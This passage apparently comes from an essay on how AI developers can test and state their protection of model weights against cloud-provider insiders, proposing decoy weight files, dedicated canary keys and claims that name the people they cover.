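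A developer can also test the provider by agreeing with it on an exercise in which one of the provider's engineers tries to reach a worthless file labeled as model weights. The developer could then see which alerts arrive and how long they take. Anthropic's 2024 plans for ASL-3 included fake model weights as bait for intruders. If a developer put such files in rented storage and encrypted them with a key used for nothing else, nobody would have a legitimate reason to decrypt them, so any use of the key would justify calling the provider immediately.

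A developer's security claim should name the people it covers. The phrase "protected against corporate espionage" led Habryka and Karnofsky to argue over whether an Amazon executive was a spy or an insider. A developer could instead write that it is protected against any single employee of its cloud providers, list the tests behind that claim, and state that it relies on the honesty of the providers' leadership. That would sound less impressive, but customers and governments would know which risk remained.
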